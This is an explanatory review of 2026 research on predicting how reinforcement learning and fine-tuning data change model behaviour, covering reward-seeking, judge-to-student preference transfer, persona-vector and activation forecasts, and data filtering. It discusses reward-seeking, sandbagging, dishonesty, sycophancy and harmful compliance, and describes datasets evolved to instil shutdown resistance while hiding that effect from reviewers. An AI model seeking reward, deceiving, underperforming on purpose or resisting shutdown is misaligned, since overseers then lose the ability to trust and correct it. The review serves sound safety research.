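Developers who train a model with reinforcement learning also choose the mixture of environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score the results. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical description of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The Price equation takes the changes in probability as given and calculates their effect on the trait, while Trait Selection Decomposition is meant to identify what causes those changes, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

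The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, training on a more varied mixture of environments should favour strategies that work across many of them. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what will earn a high score and acts accordingly. Reward-seeking may look harmless during training but could lead to bad behaviour where nobody is grading.

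*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, shows why variety could have this effect. Let p be the share of answers in which the model reasons about its reward, u the average reward when it does, and v the average reward when it does not. The expected reward is

pu + (1 − p)v

If training follows the slope of this expression, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise in proportion to p(1 − p)(u − v), which has the same form as Reflection's equation. Meanwhile, the model improves at each approach only by practising it, so u rises at a rate proportional to p and v at a rate proportional to 1 − p. If reward-seeking starts in 0.1% of answers, the model practises the ordinary approach 999 times for every reward-seeking attempt. The ordinary approach can then catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, which removes the pressure towards reward-seeking.

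Training on more environments can let reward-seeking overtake ordinary skills if reward-seeking carries over from one environment to another and ordinary skills do not. With 100 equally weighted environments, each ordinary skill gets a hundredth of the practice, while reward-seeking benefits from all of it. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it took for it to overtake ordinary skills. When the number of environments was plotted against the initial frequency of reward-seeking on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line.

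The toy model puts every answer into one of two categories and assumes that learning from different environments adds up. It also assumes the crucial difference in how well the two approaches carry over between environments, although many ordinary skills carry over well. Arithmetic is useful in many environments and does not require thinking about reward, so training on varied environments should favour it too. Good dispositions may also benefit, since Jagadeesh and colleagues obtained broad gains by rewarding beneficial traits. Variety would then strengthen any general strategy that was common enough at the start and rewarded enough, whether or not the developer wanted it.

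If the prediction is right, it limits what the additive equation can predict about reinforcement learning. A developer could measure the effect of adding each environment on its own, find no reward-seeking in any of the runs, and still get a reward-seeking model by training on all the environments together. The number of environments would have its own effect, which adding up the separate effects would miss. Testing this requires runs with the same total computation but different numbers of environments.

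### Preferences that pass through a judge's scores

All the forecasts so far need the trait to vary among the training answers, but *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where it does not. The student models, a Llama with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen with 1.7 billion, wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge scored each list. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that had been given a preference for one animal, either by an instruction such as "You love elephants" or by fine-tuning. Each run had a matching run whose judge preferred a different animal, and the researchers compared the two students' preferences after 80 updates.

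The researchers excluded two of the 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals because too few lists followed the rules. In 17 of the remaining 46, the students' preferences diverged in the same direction as their judges' preferences, and the difference was significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of tests. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal that the student named hardly ever changed.

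Lists of numbers contain no animals, so every list scores zero for liking elephants. The spread of the scores is therefore zero, and spread times agreement predicts no change. The Price equation still holds for the student's answers to questions about animals, but we can't tell from the text of the training answers that the student's answers will shift. The shift does come from the rewards. In two of the combinations, the researchers trained new students on the average of the two judges' scores, which removes the difference between the judges, and the transfer disappeared.

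To predict transfer, the researchers used a measure they call absorption, which is whether the lists that a judge's preference favours are also the lists whose reinforcement would push the student towards the same animal. Absorption was measured before training and averaged over several versions of each judge. Across 35 combinations, it correlated with the eventual transfer at 0.49, which accounts for about a quarter of the variance. This was enough to rank the combinations roughly, but the one with the highest absorption showed no detectable transfer.

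The predictions failed in several other ways. They did not identify which combinations would reach statistical significance, or how a run with a particular seed would turn out, because the run's outcome was determined between the 24th and 48th updates. Absorption also changed during training. In one combination it reversed in all four pairs of runs that the researchers recorded in detail, yet the preference still moved towards the judge's. Late in training, the sign of absorption matched the sign of the final transfer in 51 of 102 recorded pairs, no better than chance.

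The same study shows that accounting for changes after the fact is much easier than predicting them. When the researchers recalculated the relevant gradients at saved checkpoints and used the parameter changes that had actually occurred, they got the direction of the next change right in 59 of 60 intervals. They could not even rank the runs by outcome using the gradient from the start of training. The calculation was accurate for small parameter changes, but the parameters changed too much during training for the initial measurements to remain valid.

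No combination showed significant transfer when the judge came from the other model family, or when it was a larger model with 8 billion parameters, even one from the student's own family. These judges' scores still reflected their preference, but the judges favoured different lists, which did not shift the student in the same direction. Using a judge unrelated to the student may therefore reduce this kind of transfer, at least for models of this size.

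The researchers then made judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers, testing 12 combinations with 40 pairs of runs each. The three combinations with the weakest absorption showed no transfer at any point. In the other nine, the student began to move in the predicted direction. By the 80th update, transfer was statistically significant in six combinations. The student had moved towards the judge's preference in four of these and away from it in the other two, where absorption had changed during training.

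## Forecasts of behaviour made before training

Several teams have tested whether developers can predict how fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour before they pay for the run. They examined a dataset, predicted its effect, and then trained the model to check the prediction.

Geneticists make similar predictions with polygenic scores. The score for one person is

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ

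where g is the number of copies of each variant the person carries and β is the variant's effect, which geneticists have estimated in other people. They can calculate the score at birth, long before the person reaches adult height. The 12,111 known height variants explain 40% of the variance in people of European ancestry, so the best score built from them has a correlation of about 0.63 with height. If heights have a standard deviation of 6.5 cm, the score reduces the typical error of a guess from 6.5 cm to 5.0 cm. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score is taller about 72% of the time.

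### Direction, size and the effect of an intervention

A forecast can give the direction of a change (sycophancy will rise), its size (by eight points), or the effect of an intervention (removing the forum examples will limit the rise to three points). A forecast that gets one of these right may get another wrong. For example, a genetic score for height can rank people well even if some of its variants are only linked to the variants that affect height, but editing those linked variants would not change anyone's height.

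A forecast also needs to state which models it compares. A developer choosing between two mixtures wants to know how the resulting models will differ from each other, and the difference between either one and the untrained model may be a poor guide to that.

### Measuring the data with the untrained model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The basic recipe has three steps:

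1. Collect answers that show the trait and answers that do not.
2. Run the model on both sets and average the activations for each.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is the persona vector.

Projecting an activation onto v gives a single number, which is how far the activation lies in that direction. To screen a dataset, the developer has the untrained model write its own answer to each training prompt, and then calculates

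projection difference = average of (h_training − h_own) · v / |v|

where h is the activation for an answer. Suppose the training answers average 3.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 2.2. The projection difference is 0.8, which suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic. Without the subtraction, a set of prompts from users who want their poems praised might look dangerous even if its answers were no more flattering than the model's usual ones.

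The projection difference is a form of selection differential in which the model's own answers are the available population and the training answers are the selected ones. Like any selection differential, it gives the size of a response only when combined with a heritability. VentureBeat reports that the projection difference is highly predictive of how behaviour will shift. That would make it useful for ranking datasets, but a developer would still have to fine-tune on a few of them to learn how many points sycophancy changes per unit of projection difference.

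The method assumes that a direction found before training keeps its meaning afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this for Olmo 3. Adding persona vectors from early in pretraining to the activations of the finished 7-billion-parameter model still changed how strongly it showed the traits. The method also works best if training moves the activations mainly along one line. *Persona Corruption and Role Miscasting* found evidence of such shifts in models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found a related "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, but they did so by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so it was not a forecast from the data.

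### Injecting a summary of the data

A persona vector requires the developer to choose a trait in advance and collect examples of it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, avoid the second requirement. They run the untrained model on each training example, record the activation at the last token, and average these activations over the dataset. They then ask the untrained model test questions and, at every layer, add the average to its activations:

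new activation = old activation + c × average for the dataset

The constant c sets the strength of the injection. The forecast is the share of the model's answers that show the behaviour. For Qwen3-14B, forecasting took about 450 seconds of processor time on one dataset, compared with about 2,500 for fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the method on datasets designed to give a model a particular favourite animal, leader or place. They had removed every example that seemed related to the favourite, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected anything. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

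| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecast has the right direction in three of the four cases and roughly the right size in two. It fails for New York, where fine-tuning on the biased data lowered the rate. Fine-tuning on ordinary data, with no hidden preference, lowered it further, to 0.8%, so the biased data did favour New York slightly relative to that control. The injection may have captured the bias in the data but not the much larger effect of fine-tuning itself.

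The sizes are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because the researchers tried values of c from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer forecasting before training could not choose c that way, and the forecast depends heavily on c. For one set of harmless instructions, the actual rate of unsafe answers was 44.9%. The forecast was 46.9% with c at 1 and 52.1% at 2, but only 1.1% at 3, because injections that strong make the model write nonsense.

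The method also ranked the safety datasets badly. It forecast that both sets of general instructions would raise the rate of unsafe answers more than either set of programming examples. Training on the programming sets raised the rate by 7.1 and 4.7 percentage points, and training on the instruction sets raised it by 4.1 and 1.1.

A few examples were enough to pick up the hidden signal. When c was 2, four of the 8,747 Reagan examples gave the same forecast as 256. This makes sense if every example carries the same bias, but the researchers expect forecasting to be harder when biased examples are mixed with ordinary ones, as they would be in most real datasets.

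### Predicting changes in hundreds of concepts

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, forecast many changes at once without choosing the traits in advance. They studied preference tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on 259,842 pairs of answers from Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. A sparse autoencoder split the model's activations into about 65,000 features, which the researchers grouped into 814 clusters of features that tend to be active together. One cluster responds to discussions of Judaism and Christianity.

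Their main forecast works as follows:

1. For each pair, find which features are active in more than 1% of the preferred answer and which are active in more than 1% of the rejected one.
2. Give each cluster a score from +1, if all its features are active only in the preferred answer, to −1, if all are active only in the rejected one.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts in their answers, ignoring which answer was preferred.
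4. Compare a cluster's average score inside each group with its average outside, and keep the differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

The researchers then carried out the preference tuning, sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after it, and measured how much each cluster's activity had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A more specific version, which predicts how answers to a particular kind of prompt will change, had an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

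The 0.9 figure describes clusters of internal features, though Goodfire's announcement of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, presents it as agreement with what the model learns. A high value does not mean that one can predict a rate of sycophancy or harmful compliance to within a few points. The test prompts came from the training data, and the figure is for one model and one dataset.

The score in step 2 is again a selection differential, in this case the difference between preferred and rejected answers. If the R² is for a fitted line, as it usually is, it would be just as high if every cluster moved only a tenth as far as expected from its score. The slope of that line corresponds to a realised heritability, and a developer would need to know it before training to forecast how far each cluster will move.

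The method did find real problems, flagging groups of pairs in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, often one presented as fiction. Standard safety tests confirmed that preference tuning made the model comply with harmful requests more often, as it did three other models of up to 70 billion parameters. The tuned models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change may have been a general decline in refusing, which would be a correlated response in the terms of Lande's equation.

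Sycophancy was harder to forecast. Bhalla and colleagues found little clearly sycophantic data outside a small group of physics prompts, and preference tuning barely changed their model's scores on general tests of sycophancy. Blank and colleagues used about the same number of Olmo 3 pairs, but preference tuning nearly tripled sycophancy. The two studies used different tests and base models, so their results do not contradict each other. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, the preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones, so a forecast based on how sycophantic the texts look would have wrongly predicted a decrease.

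### Learning from earlier training runs

None of these methods learns from the results of earlier training, which is where a polygenic score gets its weights. Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that does. For AlignmentForecastBench, their benchmark of fine-tuned models, it predicts whether a failure mode such as deception will emerge when a given model trains on a given dataset. It uses four signals:

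- **Base rate:** how often the failure mode emerged in earlier training runs.
- **Coherence:** how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure mode. One language model samples the data and writes a short report, and another turns the report into a score.
- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode.
- **Starting rate:** how often the model already chooses the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

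The researchers fitted the weights to 2,336 outcomes from 12 models. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its mean, the forecast is

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × breadth − 0.19 × starting rate

The forecast probability is 12% when every signal is average, and 48% when coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation higher. Coherence and breadth have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression cannot separate their effects well. The negative weight on coherence therefore does not mean that coherent bad data are safer, and the forecasts are just as good without coherence.

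The test used 426 new cases. Neither the datasets nor the models had appeared in the earlier runs, and the five models were stronger than the previous twelve. The researchers measured success mainly by AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a case in which the failure mode emerged gets a higher forecast than a case in which it did not.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
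| The model itself, before fine-tuning | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, given a description and 100 examples | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| Base rate alone | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models responded to the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| A frontier model given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Four signals with fitted weights | 0.801 |

The models that forecast their own behaviour scored low, but they were also weaker than the frontier forecasters, so their scores may not be a good measure of self-knowledge. The frontier model given the four signals ranked the cases almost as well as the fitted equation did, but its probabilities were much less accurate.

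The equation's probabilities had an average squared error of 0.134, compared with 0.173 for giving every case the true overall rate of 22%. The equation therefore accounted for about 23% of the variance in outcomes. As a rough comparison, genetic predictions account for 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry and 10–20% in other populations. The lower range is the fairer comparison because Chen and colleagues tested their equation on new models and new data.

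Pooling the failure modes inflates these scores, because some modes are more common than others. Within a single failure mode, a forecast from the base rate and starting rate scored 0.700, and adding the signals from reading the data raised the score to about 0.80. Reading the data therefore helps a developer who is screening datasets for one behaviour, such as deception.

The equation is much worse at predicting differences between models. For two models trained on the same dataset, the only input that differs is the starting rate, and its effect was small and statistically uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. The equation therefore cannot predict most of the apparent interaction between model and dataset, which was the largest part of the variance in their benchmark.

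Accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 training outcomes, so collecting more outcomes for the same four signals would probably not help. Polygenic scores, by contrast, keep improving with larger samples because they have thousands of effects to estimate. The forecaster gives the probability that a failure mode will emerge, but not the size of the increase.

### From a forecast to an intervention

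Chen and colleagues then used their forecasts to filter data. In each round, the system forecasts the risk of every failure mode, and a language model removes examples that show any behaviour whose forecast risk is too high. The rounds repeat until no forecast risk is above its normal level. This removed 244 of 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations.

Filtering reduced misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions in all four models in the main comparison. To check whether the choice of examples mattered, the researchers also removed 244 examples at random. The table shows how many percentage points of misalignment fine-tuning added, averaged over 15 failure modes.

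| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Forecast-based filtering worked better than random removal on two models and worse on GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning another model, Qwen3.6-27B, added almost no misalignment under any condition.

The random removals also give a rough idea of the noise. The additive equation predicts that a random cut will change nothing, apart from any effect of having less data. Random cuts moved the results by +2.03, +0.41 and −0.55 points, while filtering moved them by −1.13, −0.26 and −0.11. In each model, the apparent benefit of filtering is smaller than the change from a random cut, so repeated runs with different seeds would be needed to establish it.

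Filtering worked better when there were more bad examples to remove. When the researchers replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic business advice, filtering cut the added misalignment by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% in Nemotron. In a separate test, the forecasts helped a language model find examples of sandbagging, or deliberately poor work, but the model still caught only 21% of them.

The benefit did not clearly extend to open conversation. The researchers ran 1,500 audits of GPT-4.1 for each version of the data. In each audit, another model talked to GPT-4.1 for up to 30 turns, and a judge rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The 0.04 difference between the last two is indistinguishable from zero.

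Bhalla and colleagues could also change the training process. They used reward shaping, which lowers the reward in proportion to how strongly an answer shows an unwanted concept. This was the most reliable method across their four models for reducing compliance with harmful requests. It increased refusals of these requests while largely avoiding extra refusals of harmless ones. A stronger penalty can push the model towards the opposite behaviour, which filtering cannot do because it only removes the data that teach the unwanted one.

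Runjin Chen and colleagues added the persona vector for an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. Because the vector already produces the trait, the model learns less of it from the data, and the trait is weaker once the developer stops adding the vector. Bhalla and colleagues found that similar methods can backfire. When they pushed the preferred answers towards refusal during training, the model's refusal direction became less effective, apparently because training had counteracted the push. Pushing the rejected answers towards refusal worked better.

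Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce five kinds of formatting, including bold type, tables and emoji, one at a time. Most methods that reduced one kind also reduced the others, because they acted on a general formatting style. Methods based on single features were more selective but had a smaller effect on the target.

The results were weakest for four behaviours tied to particular prompts: flattering users who ask speculative physics questions, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question comes from, and inventing links to resources on sensitive topics. Preference tuning increased all four, as forecast. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Picking the best of several interventions also tends to exaggerate its effect.

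The fan fiction case shows that a correct forecast may not provide a remedy. After the researchers removed the matching examples from the preference data, preference tuning still increased the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier supervised fine-tuning data. They suggest that the model had already learned the behaviour from those examples, and that other preference data amplified it.

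### Datasets designed to have surprising effects

Developers have already trained models on data that looked harmless but had harmful effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a set of business-skills examples that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later found had made it less honest. Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with such effects, too few to test forecasters properly, so Ye and colleagues set out to produce thousands.

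One method applies artificial selection to datasets. It starts with a population of short descriptions of possible datasets. A language model writes each dataset, and the researchers fine-tune a model with 1.7 billion parameters on it. A description scores well if the fine-tuned model shows a target behaviour and other language models rate the data as natural and fail to guess its effect. The highest-scoring descriptions survive, and a language model makes small changes to them to produce the next generation. The scoring rule is a kind of selection index that favours concealment as well as the target behaviour.

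Ye and colleagues used this and three other methods to produce 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. The eight target behaviours include resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

The researchers then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read a sample of datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each one would produce. Many datasets produced several behaviours, so a random choice would have been right 50% of the time. The participants were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. The model's advantage is less impressive than it looks, because it named the behaviour that the dataset was designed to produce in only 57% of cases, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which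 67% of the datasets produced. Always giving that answer would have scored about 67%, slightly more than the participants did.

Ye and colleagues think resistance to shutdown was so common because fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with the test questions, which it had previously answered with a disclaimer or a standard refusal. A forecaster could get credit for predicting a specific disposition when the main change is that the model refuses less.

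The accuracy figures do not apply to ordinary training data, because Ye and colleagues selected many of these datasets for having fooled language models, which makes them harder to judge. The datasets are most useful for showing what a forecaster misses. A method that looks for visible corruption, such as Chen and colleagues', may do badly on data chosen to look harmless, while one that uses the model's activations might detect something a reader cannot.

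Selection also favours datasets that produced a side effect by chance in their first training run. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on their datasets again, some did not reproduce it. Even a perfect forecaster of average effects would therefore appear to make mistakes if it were scored on single runs.

Many of the effects also occurred in other models. When the researchers trained five more Llama and Qwen models on every dataset, 72% of the datasets produced the target behaviour in all five. This was true of 84% of the datasets whose effects every language-model judge had predicted, and 53% of those whose effects none had predicted. The effects that are hardest to foresee from the text therefore seem to depend more on the model, so reading the data more carefully would not be enough to predict them.
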